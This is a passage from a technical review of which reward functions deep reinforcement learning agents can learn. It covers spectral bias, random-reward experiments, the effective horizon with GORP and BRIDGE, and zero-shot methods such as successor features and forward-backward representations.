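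Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a value function can be much more complex than the reward it is based on. In their introductory example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the only reward is for reaching the string of all zeros. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward from every string with an even number of ones and from no others. Changing any single bit of the state therefore switches its value between zero and a positive number. A logic circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the reward and the dynamics with a modest number of gates, but needs exponentially many to compute the optimal Q-function.

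Yet the best policy in this example is easy to describe: flip any two ones, and once the string is all zeros, leave it alone. An agent that learns the dynamics and plans ahead, or one that learns a policy directly, may not need the complicated function. The proof also covers only circuits of fixed depth, and deeper circuits can check whether a number is odd or even with far fewer gates. Zhu and colleagues did find a milder version of the same gap in simulated robots, where networks consistently approximated the dynamics and the reward more accurately than the optimal Q-function.

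### Changing the learner

Spectral bias is a property of the network, so a designer can weaken it, for example by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* reports that smooth functions such as tanh strengthen the bias, while ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, weakens it.

Fourier features go further by making the first layer compute sin(Wx + b), where x is the state and large weights W produce fast waves. The later layers then receive less similar inputs for neighbouring states, so correcting the network's output for one state changes its output for the others less. Yang and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on difficult simulated robots, with a fraction of the computation. Li and Pathak had already seen similar gains from a similar design but gave the opposite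 explanation, that the features made the value function smoother and kept the network from fitting noise.

Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two explanations by measuring the frequencies each design had learned by the end of training. Both designs reached similar, high frequencies whatever frequency they started from, which supports Yang and colleagues' explanation. When noise was added to the agent's observations, networks with Fourier features lost more performance than ordinary ReLU networks. In a separate test on the value function of MountainCar, the Fourier-feature networks fitted the training states more precisely but failed on regions left out of training, where the ReLU network did well. Penalising large weights recovered part of the lost performance.

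The best setting also differs between tasks. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) replaces the input of a deep Q-network with Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate faster as their degree rises. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, polynomials up to degree 4 worked very well, but performance collapsed when the degree went up to 8. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, degree 8 led to a better final policy. According to the paper, CartPole has a simple value function, so the higher-degree polynomials only fitted noise in the network's own targets, whereas Acrobot's value function has details that need them. When two rewards are compared using one fixed network, the results may therefore depend as much on the network as on the rewards.

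### Experiments with random rewards

Few studies have directly tested deep agents on rewards without structure. The most informative, from 2018, adapts a well-known result about image classifiers. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can memorise completely random labels for their training images, which does not help them label new ones.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes containing objects with positive and negative rewards. In the ordinary version, each type of object always has the same reward. In the random version, each object in each training maze has an even chance of having the sign of its reward reversed. The signs in a maze stay the same every time the agent returns to it, so there is an objective to learn, but the signs in one maze provide no information about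 those in another. They rescaled the rewards so that the best possible return in every maze was 2.1. The results below are for agents with convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, in the easiest mazes.

| Training mazes | Return in training, ordinary signs | Return in training, random signs | Return in new mazes after ordinary signs | Return in new mazes after random signs |
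|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

Judging by training returns alone, random signs were almost as easy to learn as ordinary ones with up to 1,000 training mazes. The difference appeared at 10,000. Additional mazes with ordinary signs gave the agent more examples of the same rule, and it did better in new mazes (which always had ordinary signs), whereas each additional maze with random signs was another set of facts to memorise.

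The size of the shortfall depended on the network. A larger convolutional network raised the training return with 10,000 random mazes from 1.2 to 1.6. A network without shared filters reached 1.3, but after training on ordinary signs it did worse in new mazes than the smaller convolutional network. Even 1.2 is far above an untrained agent's negative return, so the agents learned a good deal about a reward with no regularity across mazes. How much they could learn depended on how much they could store.

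Another experiment from the same year looks similar but is harder to interpret. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) divided the pole's angle in CartPole into three ranges and multiplied the reward in each by a random number between −1 and 1. An agent that always began from the same starting state learned the random reward. With 100 starting states, performance collapsed once all three ranges had random multipliers. But the multipliers also changed with the starting state, so the same angle could earn a positive reward in one episode and a negative one in the next. To an agent that sees only the current observation, which doesn't show which multipliers apply, the reward is close to random. The paper also measured performance on the original reward, which any policy that keeps the pole upright satisfies.

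Their test with handwritten digits is cleaner. The agent uncovered an image piece by piece and earned a reward for naming its label. When the labels were random, a larger network memorised the labels of all 10,000 training images but could not label new ones.

A fresh network can easily memorise arbitrary numbers for a fixed set of states. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave networks a target of the form sin(100,000 × f(x)), where f is another network with random parameters. The large multiplier makes the targets for similar states almost unrelated. Randomly initialised networks could fit this target on an agent's stored experience within 2,000 training steps. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar test and likens it to fitting the value targets of a random reward function.

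After some reinforcement learning, however, the same networks took longer to fit new random targets. Lyle and colleagues found that wider networks lost less of this ability, but even the widest that fitted on one graphics processor lost some. This could be a particular problem for an agent with a structureless reward, because it discovers the reward gradually and has to keep memorising new facts with a network that is getting worse at it. They built a task that could test this, in which the correct action for each image is either its true class or a random label. However, they used it to study the networks' ability to learn new targets and did not compare the agents' returns.

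Random rewards can also be smooth, and agents may still learn little from them. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wanted simulated robots to learn varied behaviours without a designed reward. Their baseline used random linear rewards, R(s) = v·s, where s lists the robot's positions and velocities and v is a random direction. One policy had to learn 64 such rewards at once, with an extra input indicating which one applied.

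Training was extremely difficult. In each run, the simulated cheetah learned little more than one forward speed and one backward speed, the swimmer hardly moved, and the four-legged ant behaved inconsistently even when the reward stayed the same. Much of the training difficulty came from learning 64 behaviours together, since training on single rewards was somewhat easier. But single rewards produced no better behaviour, so the number of rewards is not the whole explanation.

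These results are weak evidence of whether the agents learned their rewards, because Achiam and colleagues measured distance travelled and the number of turns, not the return on the random reward. A linear reward always favours an extreme, such as maximum speed in one direction or a fully bent joint. A robot that earns a high return by holding an awkward pose would score close to zero for distance. To distinguish a reward that is hard to learn from one whose best behaviour looks dull, an experiment would have to report the normalised score on the reward that the agent was trained on.

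## What predicts which tasks deep reinforcement learning can solve?

Agents solve some tasks with sparse rewards easily and fail on some with dense rewards, so sparsity doesn't determine whether an agent will learn a reward, and neither does jaggedness. A better predictor would combine the reward and the environment's dynamics in a single number. To look for one, Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN on a set of environments and compared what the algorithms could learn to exact calculations for the same environments. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy directly, in small steps.

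### Turning games into tables

Exact calculations need a complete list of states, but for many common test environments nobody knew even how many states there were. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments. It has 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small gridworlds with walls, doors and keys). For each environment, a program started from the first state and tried every action in every state it reached. It then merged states with the same screen, rewards and successors.

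Episodes were cut to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable, but some tables still have tens of millions of states. In most of the Atari games, one action lasts half a second, so ten steps are five seconds of play.

Given a table, one can calculate Q-functions exactly by working backwards from the last step. For the random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability,

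Q_random(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over a′ of Q_random(s′, a′).

The best policy's Q-function has the same formula with the maximum in place of the average.

### Acting on the values of random play

In 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy. This is surprising because those values assume that every later move will be random. On the five-by-five grid with a reward in the corner, for example, a step towards the corner makes a random walk more likely to get there in time, so steps towards the corner have the highest values.

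Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give an example where choosing the action with the highest value under random play is a mistake. A racer chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one turn leads to a fast finish worth 1 and the other into a chasm worth 0. In the forest, both turns lead to a slow finish worth 3/4. Random play earns 1/2 on average on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, so an agent that follows these values takes the forest, although it could earn 1 by taking the ridge and turning the right way. If the slow finish were worth 1/4, the same agent would take the ridge. Both versions have the same dynamics and the same best route, so the reward for the slow finish alone determines whether the values of random play lead the agent to that route.

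Laidlaw and colleagues then trained PPO on every environment for up to 5 million timesteps.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| is optimal | 80 | 24 | 77% |
| is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 29% |

An agent that came close to the best possible return still counted as a failure. The 24 failures in the top row show that correct values are not enough, because an agent also has to estimate them from experience, which is hard if random play almost never earns a reward.

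### GORP and the effective horizon

To take account of this, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It fixes one action at a time, from the first timestep to the last, and has two settings, k and m. At each timestep it does the following:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with the actions already fixed, continue with the sequence and end with random actions.
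3. Average the reward that each sequence earned from the current timestep onwards.
4. Fix the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

With k = 1, GORP estimates the random policy's Q-function and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. A larger k adds planning. In the mountain race, k = 2 is enough, because GORP then tries both turns on the ridge separately and finds the finish that is worth 1.

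With A actions and T timesteps, GORP plays A^k × m episodes of T steps at each of T timesteps, or T²A^k m steps in total. One can write m as a power of A and add the exponents. If m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and GORP needs T²A^H timesteps. The worst case for any algorithm grows with A^T, so a task is much easier than the worst case when H is much smaller than T.

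Suppose the agent in the earlier task, with ten steps and four actions, earns 1 for each correct action until it makes a mistake, and nothing after that. One episode per action is enough to identify the correct one, so k = 1 and m = 1. This gives H = 1 + log₄ 1 = 1, and GORP needs 10² × 4 = 400 timesteps.

Now suppose that only the complete correct sequence earns a reward. If GORP chooses at random between tied actions, the settings that need the fewest timesteps include k = 9 and m = 2. At the first timestep, GORP tries the correct first nine actions twice, each time followed by a random tenth, and at least one try earns the reward with probability 7/16. If both fail, GORP still has a one-in-four chance of guessing the first action, so it chooses that action correctly 58% of the time. After a correct first action, it tries every remaining sequence and always finds the reward. The effective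 horizon is therefore 9 + log₄ 2, or 9.5, and GORP needs about 52 million timesteps. Acting on the random policy's exact values would be optimal in this task too, but they are so small that estimating them takes many samples.

For tasks without negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that GORP needs no more episodes per sequence than

m = 6 ln(2TA^k) × max [ Q(s, a) V*(s) / Δ(s)² ].

Here Q is the random policy's Q-function after k − 1 steps of planning, Δ is the gap between its best and second-best values in a state, and V* is the value under the best policy. The maximum is over actions and over states that an optimal policy visits. A small gap makes learning slow. Unlike Sowerby and colleagues' action gap, this ratio does not depend on the units of reward.

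Delaying all rewards to the end of the episode doesn't change H, because GORP uses only total rewards. Rajan and colleagues found that real agents are more sensitive to delay.

### Comparing predictions with PPO and DQN

PPO and DQN work very differently from GORP, so it was an open question whether the amount of experience GORP needs would help predict how much they need. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective-horizon bound with four others. Two are the worst case and R-MAX's bound of states × actions × steps. The covering-length bound depends on how many episodes of random play it takes to try every action in every state, and the planning-window bound depends on how far ahead an agent must search if it ignores all later rewards.

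| Bound | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO | Accuracy for PPO | Accuracy for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion-fold | 63% | 76% |
| R-MAX | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20-fold | 67% | 77% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million-fold | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000-fold | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31-fold | 86% | 86% |

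The correlations compare how the bound and the algorithm rank the environments that the algorithm solved. Accuracy is the share of all 155 environments for which the bound, with the best cut-off, correctly predicts whether the algorithm succeeds within 5 million timesteps.

The effective horizon ranks environments best for both algorithms. Its correlation is 0.77 for DQN and slightly higher for PPO. It is also clearly better than the alternatives at predicting whether PPO will succeed, but two older bounds predict DQN's success almost as well. DQN solved 117 of the environments, so always predicting success would be right 75% of the time.

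The first three bounds in the table do not depend on the reward, so they cannot explain why one reward is easier to learn than another in the same environment.

Full-length Atari games have too many states to list in a table, but GORP can still play them. In deterministic versions of seven games, GORP with k = 1 beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others. This is indirect evidence that random play is also informative over longer episodes.

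### When only the reward changes

Most of these comparisons are between environments that differ in both reward and dynamics. Reward shaping is a cleaner test because it changes only the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks by adding potential-based rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. The added rewards were for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects.

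For PPO, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 with the effective horizon and 0.20 with the planning window. For DQN, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions of the size of the change were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, which is worse than predicting no change at all (1.3 and 1.9). Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but these figures support at most a rough ranking. The figures also exclude tasks that an algorithm solved in only one of the two versions, which are the cases where shaping mattered most.

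The effective horizon can also be defined for learning that starts from a pretrained policy, by replacing GORP's random actions with that policy's actions. Its value changes because the pretrained policy may find rewards that random play misses. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments, using policies trained on human play or on other Procgen levels, and report that the new effective horizon accurately predicted the change in PPO's learning time.

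### Adding chance to the environment

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is useless if the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to environments with chance. They scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and define

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A (1/Δ_k²)),

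where Δ_k is the smallest gap in any state after k − 1 steps of planning, and the minimum is over values of k for which acting greedily is optimal.

Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random like GORP but trains a neural network to predict the results. Because the network generalises, SQIRL does not have to return to the same state many times. It then plans by fitting the network to the reward plus its own best estimate for the next state, k − 1 times. For many kinds of function, the number of timesteps it needs grows roughly as

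k T³ A^H̄ d / ε,

where d measures how complex the functions are and ε is how far below the best return the policy may fall.

The tests of SQIRL used versions of the BRIDGE environments in which each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the best. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed on. Its learning times had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's.

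This suggests that PPO and DQN often succeed for the same reason as SQIRL, though Laidlaw and colleagues searched for SQIRL's best k and m in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN much less. The comparison is also between algorithms, so it is only indirect evidence that H̄ is predictive.

### What a table of states leaves out

A version of Pong limited to 30 steps shows the main weakness of the original measure. GORP needed more than 80 million timesteps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to hit the ball once can do it again in later rounds, whereas GORP learns every timestep separately.

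In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) make the broader criticism that difficulty measures calculated from a task's table of states, dynamics and rewards ignore how the agent observes the states. They trained DQN on environments with the same table but showed the agent the states in different forms, such as a short list of numbers or an image. Performance often depended more on the form than on the calculated difficulty, which was a poor predictor by itself. They studied older measures, not the effective horizon, but the criticism also applies to the effective horizon, because it is the same for any two tasks with the same table, even if the states in one are much harder for a network to interpret.

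Karwowski and Douglas connect the effective horizon to a flaw they call incoherence. An incoherent agent chooses each action as if its later actions will be random, even though it will choose them well. In 140 small, randomly generated environments, incoherence had a correlation of 0.40 with how often the action that would be best if later actions were random differed from the actual best action, and of 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon. Both correlations are weak, and because the experiments involved no deep networks, they do not test whether the effective horizon predicts which tasks deep reinforcement learning can solve.

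### Benchmarks are not a fair sample of rewards

The two-thirds figure doesn't describe rewards in general, because it comes from benchmarks whose designers had reason to avoid rewards that a learner would never find. People designed Atari games for other people to play, and a game usually lets beginners score before they play well. Researchers designed Procgen and MiniGrid for agents to learn.

The figure also varies widely between the three sources. Acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in all 33 MiniGrid tasks, 42 of the 55 Procgen levels (76%) and 29 of the 67 Atari environments (43%). The MiniGrid result was guaranteed because each task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing else. An action's value under the random policy is therefore the probability of reaching the goal after taking that action and then acting randomly. If that probability is above zero,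 a route to the goal still exists and an optimal policy will reach it. Every action with a positive random value is therefore optimal, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove for all deterministic tasks of this kind.

Shortening the episodes probably raised the figure too. Breakout has the property when limited to 10 or 20 steps, but not in the versions with 30 or more. Pong has it at 20 steps but not at 30. These versions count as separate environments, so the 155 are not independent evidence.

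Laidlaw and colleagues also excluded games with too many states even at ten steps, and environments where every sequence of actions earns the same total reward. The second rule removes any game in which no reward can be earned before the cut-off. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for its sparse rewards, ten steps were too few to earn any reward and 20 produced too many states, so the researchers used 15 steps and a different action length.

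By contrast, acting greedily on a structureless reward rarely finds the best outcome when a task involves many choices. Suppose an agent moves through a tree by making two choices between two actions, and the reward at each of the four endpoints is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The branch with the higher average contains the best endpoint with probability 5/6. With ten choices, each of the first two branches has 512 endpoints, so its average is a very poor guide to its best reward. The greedy agent gets its first choice right only about 54% of the time, and it still has nine choices to make. Environments where different routes lead back to the same states may be easier. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train agents on structureless rewards, so PPO's 29% success rate on tasks without the property may not apply to them.

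## Can one agent learn to serve every reward function?

Most of the agents discussed so far were trained on a single reward function from the start. An agent could instead learn how its environment works without any reward and receive its goal afterwards. If it then did equally well whatever the goal, differences in learnability would hardly matter, so such experiments offer the strongest evidence for goal-agnostic competence. There is also a proof that this competence is possible in small environments.

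### Exploring before there is a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without reward for a number of episodes and records its states and actions. In the second, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed. Without acting any further, it must use the record to compute a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

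Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For every state and every timestep, set a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise, and run an existing algorithm on it. This yields policies that reach the state about as often as any policy can.
2. Choose among these policies at random and record the episodes.
3. Count the recorded transitions to estimate the dynamics.
4. Given a reward function, plan with the estimated dynamics.

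The agent first trains on a long series of sparse-reward tasks, so it prepares for every reward function by learning the sparsest ones. It can ignore states that every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching, because they add almost nothing to any return.

The table gives the number of episodes needed with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter little when ε is small.

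| What the agent must be able to do | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Optimise one reward, known in advance | S A H² / ε² |
| Optimise any reward (lower bound for all algorithms) | S² A H² / ε² |
| Optimise any reward (upper bound for this algorithm) | S² A H⁵ / ε² |

In the worst environments, covering every reward therefore takes at least S times as many episodes as learning one known reward. The extra episodes are needed because transitions are random. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with nearly equal probabilities. For one known reward, the agent only needs to estimate the average reward that follows the action, and its errors about the separate probabilities mostly cancel out. But an adversary who knows the agent's estimates can put a reward of 1 on the states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. The errors then add up, so the agent has to estimate all the probabilities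 accurately. In an environment without randomness, the agent can learn every transition by trying each action once in each state. On the five-by-five grid, that means 100 transitions, after which the agent can plan for any reward.

An agent needs much less data to prepare for many reward functions than for all possible ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound for N reward functions that grows with S × A × log N, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, so going from a thousand reward functions to a million doubles the bound. In linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that not knowing the reward in advance makes learning no harder.

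In a small finite environment, the amount of experience an agent needs can be independent of its goal, even if the reward has no structure. But these bounds apply only to the number of episodes, not to computation, and the agent has to plan again for each reward. The algorithm also has to visit every state that matters, which is impossible for a robot or an agent whose states are camera images.

### From a reward to its values

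Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove the planning as well. After training without rewards, the agent receives a reward function and acts on it at once, with only a little arithmetic in between. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trace the main methods back to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a policy π, it is a table of discounted visit counts:

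M(s₀, a₀, s) = E[ 1(s₁ = s) + γ 1(s₂ = s) + γ² 1(s₃ = s) + … ]

Here 1(s₁ = s) is 1 if the agent's next state is s and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each count by the reward in that state and adding up gives the Q-function of π:

Q = M r

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy moves the agent back and forth between two cells, X and Y, starting with a move into X. The discounted number of visits to X is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or 5.26, and the number for Y is 0.9 times that, or 4.74. A reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y therefore gives a Q-value of 0.53, and a reward of 2 in Y alone gives 9.47. The agent needs no new experience for either calculation, because M depends only on the dynamics and the policy.

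The table has an entry for every combination of state, action and future state, which means 2,500 entries on the five-by-five grid and far too many in a large environment. It also covers only one policy, so it gives that policy's value under every reward function but not the best policy for each.

Successor features shrink the table by describing each state with a short list of d numbers, φ(s). The agent learns ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of the features of the states it will visit, instead of counting visits to each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, then Q = ψ·w. For example, if the features are the column and row numbers, the reward "half the column number minus a fifth of the row number" has weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

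To find good policies as well as evaluate them, the agent trains a family of policies, one for each vector z of d numbers. The policy π_z always takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. When the agent is given a reward function, it fits the function as closely as it can with a weighted sum of the features, uses the weights as z, and follows π_z. If the fit is exact and training has succeeded, this policy is optimal.

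Someone has to supply the features, however. The forward-backward method (FB) learns them together with the policies, by approximating the successor representation as a product of two networks:

M(s₀, a₀, s) ≈ F(s₀, a₀, z)·B(s) ρ(s)

where ρ(s) is how often state s occurs in the training data. Given a reward, the agent sets z to the average of r(s)B(s) over the data. Putting this into Q = M r gives

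Q(s₀, a₀) = F(s₀, a₀, z) · [ sum over s of ρ(s) B(s) r(s) ] = F(s₀, a₀, z)·z.

During training, FB defines π_z as the policy that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. By the equation above, F(s, a, z)·z is the Q-value of π_z under the new reward. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function in every state, which is the condition for being optimal. If the product were exact, one pair of networks would contain an optimal policy for every reward function.

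### Comparison with agents trained on each reward

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks. One was to reach any of 20 goals in a maze. The others involved moving three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker (stand, walk, run, flip), a cheetah (walk and run, forwards and backwards) and a four-legged robot (stand, walk, run, jump). The agents first learned from recordings of exploration that contained no rewards, using 50 features, or 100 in the maze. They then received 10,000 samples of the reward or, in the maze, the goal's position. For comparison, a standard algorithm, TD3, trained separately on each task, using the same recordings labelled with that task's reward.

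FB reached 85% of TD3's score on the best set of recordings and 81% on average over three sets. Successor features based on the slowest-changing patterns in the environment came second, with 74%. These patterns resemble the slow waves around the ring, which ordinary networks also learn first. The other features worked well on some tasks and badly on others. Features that describe the state well are not always good for describing goals. In the maze, features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the state, failed even though the state was just a position (x, y), which needs no compression. A weighted sum of x and y is highest at the edge of the maze, so it cannot direct the agent to a goal in the middle.

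An 85% score is impressive for an agent that never trained on the task, but it is calculated by dividing the agent's return by TD3's without first subtracting a random policy's return. This favours the general agent wherever random behaviour earns some reward. TD3 also did poorly on some recordings, which makes it easier to match there.

By 2025, the approach worked on humanoids. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. A user can give it a motion to copy, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise. It was competitive with methods trained for the specific task and better than earlier unsupervised methods. Later that year, *BFM-Zero* (2025) put a single model with the same three uses on a real Unitree G1 robot. Given simple rewards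 for walking or turning speed, wrist height or pelvis height, the robot moved, raised its arms or crouched accordingly. It also recovered from hard shoves.

Meta Motivo achieved this partly by favouring some goals over others. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that plain FB gives little guidance about which policies to learn, and that with a limited number of features and poor data it tends to collapse to a few policies of little use. They therefore added a penalty for behaviour that differs from a large collection of recorded human movement. During training, they drew some of the vectors z from those recordings, some from states the agent had visited, and the rest uniformly. The model can still accept any reward, but its training focused most on human-like behaviour.

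*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) identifies another difficulty in training FB, a circular dependency. The networks must describe the policies' future states, but the policies depend on the networks, so the usual proof that repeated updates converge does not apply. The paper's alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor representation of one fixed policy, the one that produced the data, then acts greedily on that policy's values. In simple test problems, its errors were about 100,000 times smaller than FB's, and across ten simulated control domains its zero-shot performance was 24% better on average.

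One-step FB does not guarantee an optimal policy, even in theory, because acting greedily on another policy's values can be suboptimal. This approach often works on benchmark tasks, as Laidlaw and colleagues found using a random policy's values, but it may not work for structureless rewards.

All these agents also depend on what their exploration covered. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, trained several copies of the forward network and had the agent follow the policies whose estimated values varied most across the copies. With this method, FB needed considerably less data to do well on a range of simulated control tasks than with other exploration methods.

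### What 50 features can capture

Touati and colleagues point out that FB has less of an advantage over successor features than its apparent coverage of every reward suggests. With d features, either method guarantees an optimal policy only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward product needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 100 on the five-by-five grid and infinitely many in a continuous environment. With fewer dimensions, the values for some rewards have errors that more training or a larger network cannot remove.

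Suppose there are 1,000 states that occur equally often in the data, and 50 features. A structureless reward assigns each state an independent random number, so its variance is spread evenly, on average, over 1,000 independent directions. The features cover 50 of those directions, and therefore 5% of the variance on average. This is true whichever 50 features the designer or the network chose, as long as the choice came before the reward.

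In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) proves a similar result for Q-functions. A correct Q-function satisfies Q = r + γPQ, where P gives the probabilities of moving between state-action pairs under the policy. If Q is estimated from d features, the squared error in this equation, averaged over suitably scaled structureless rewards, equals the number of state-action pairs minus d for any choice of features.

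If the 1,000 states are arranged in a ring, a smooth random reward can be built from sine and cosine waves, with each wave's variance inversely proportional to its average squared change from one state to the next. Excluding the constant, the sines and cosines at the 25 lowest frequencies give 50 features, which capture about 98% of this reward's variance but 5% of a structureless reward's.

An agent can behave optimally without an accurate copy of the reward. Touati and colleagues note that on a ring of any size, one sine and one cosine are enough to reach every possible goal optimally. With 1,000 states, these two features capture only 0.2% of the variance in a reward that is nonzero at a single state. But their closest fit to that reward is a smooth curve that peaks at the goal, so an agent that always moves towards higher fitted reward gets there by the shortest route.

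When a reward has no structure, the state with the highest fitted reward is a poor choice. Suppose the agent can quickly reach any of the 1,000 states and stay there, and each state's reward is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest reward is then 3.24 on average. If the 50 features cover all the states equally, as slow waves do, the fitted reward in each state has a variance of only 0.05. An agent that goes to the state with the highest fitted reward then earns at most 0.83 on average, about a quarter of what it would earn in the best state.

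Very different features can earn much more reward without capturing any more of the variance. If each of the 50 features is 1 in a different state and 0 everywhere else, the agent gets the exact rewards of those 50 states and no information about the other 950. It goes to the best of the 50 and earns 2.25 on average, or 69% of the maximum. But for 95% of single-state goals, every feature is zero at the goal, so the features don't indicate where to go.

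### Different rewards need different features

An agent's features thus determine which goals it serves well, so the choice of features depends on which rewards are likely. In the paper on the zero-shot loss, Ollivier considers white noise, smooth rewards, single-goal rewards, and scattered rewards, which have several randomly weighted goals. A single goal in state s has a reward of 1/ρ(s), so rarely visited goals get larger rewards and the average reward over the data is always 1. In a continuous environment, a fixed reward of 1 at a single point would be useless, because an agent almost never hits a point exactly.

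The usual method for successor features is to fit the reward with a given set of features, then act optimally for the fitted reward. For white-noise rewards, this is the best possible use of those features on average, because they give no information about the part of the reward they can't represent. The fitted reward is therefore also the best guess of the whole reward.

The best features for white-noise rewards are unexpectedly narrow. When the agent can reach any state and stay there, discounting is weak, and only one feature is allowed, the best feature is positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else. The agent compares the rewards of those two states and goes to the better one. Smooth random rewards lead to the same solution, except that the two states should be far apart, because neighbouring states have similar rewards. Single-goal rewards require features that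 differ in every state, so that the agent can tell where the goal is. Ollivier therefore suggests training on a mixture of reward distributions, but leaves open how far this would prevent overspecialised skills.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* reaches a different conclusion for more cautious agents. If a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the policy that produced its data, the same features are approximately optimal for white noise, single goals and scattered rewards. In deterministic environments with weak discounting, these features are slow patterns similar to those that did well in the 13-task comparison. With very strong discounting, they are fast patterns, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions. The conclusion differs because the narrow features suit an agent that can go straight to the best state it knows of, and a cautious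 agent can only shift its usual behaviour slightly towards better regions. It is unclear how strong the penalty must be in practice, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning these features.

### Training and testing on random rewards

A more direct approach is to train on many random rewards and hope that new ones resemble them. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* does this with a method called FRE. A third of its training rewards are random goals, and the rest are the random linear functions and random neural networks described earlier. One network compresses a few states and their rewards into a vector z, and another predicts the rewards of other states from z. A policy then learns to maximise each training reward, given its z. Unlike in successor features and FB, z does not have to be a linear function of the reward.

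The paper rules out completely random functions as training rewards because only a full list of their values can represent them. Also, no network could infer such a function's value in other states from the 32 samples that FRE receives at test time.

One test environment is a large maze in which a simulated four-legged ant has to move according to different rewards. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

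| Reward in the ant maze | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
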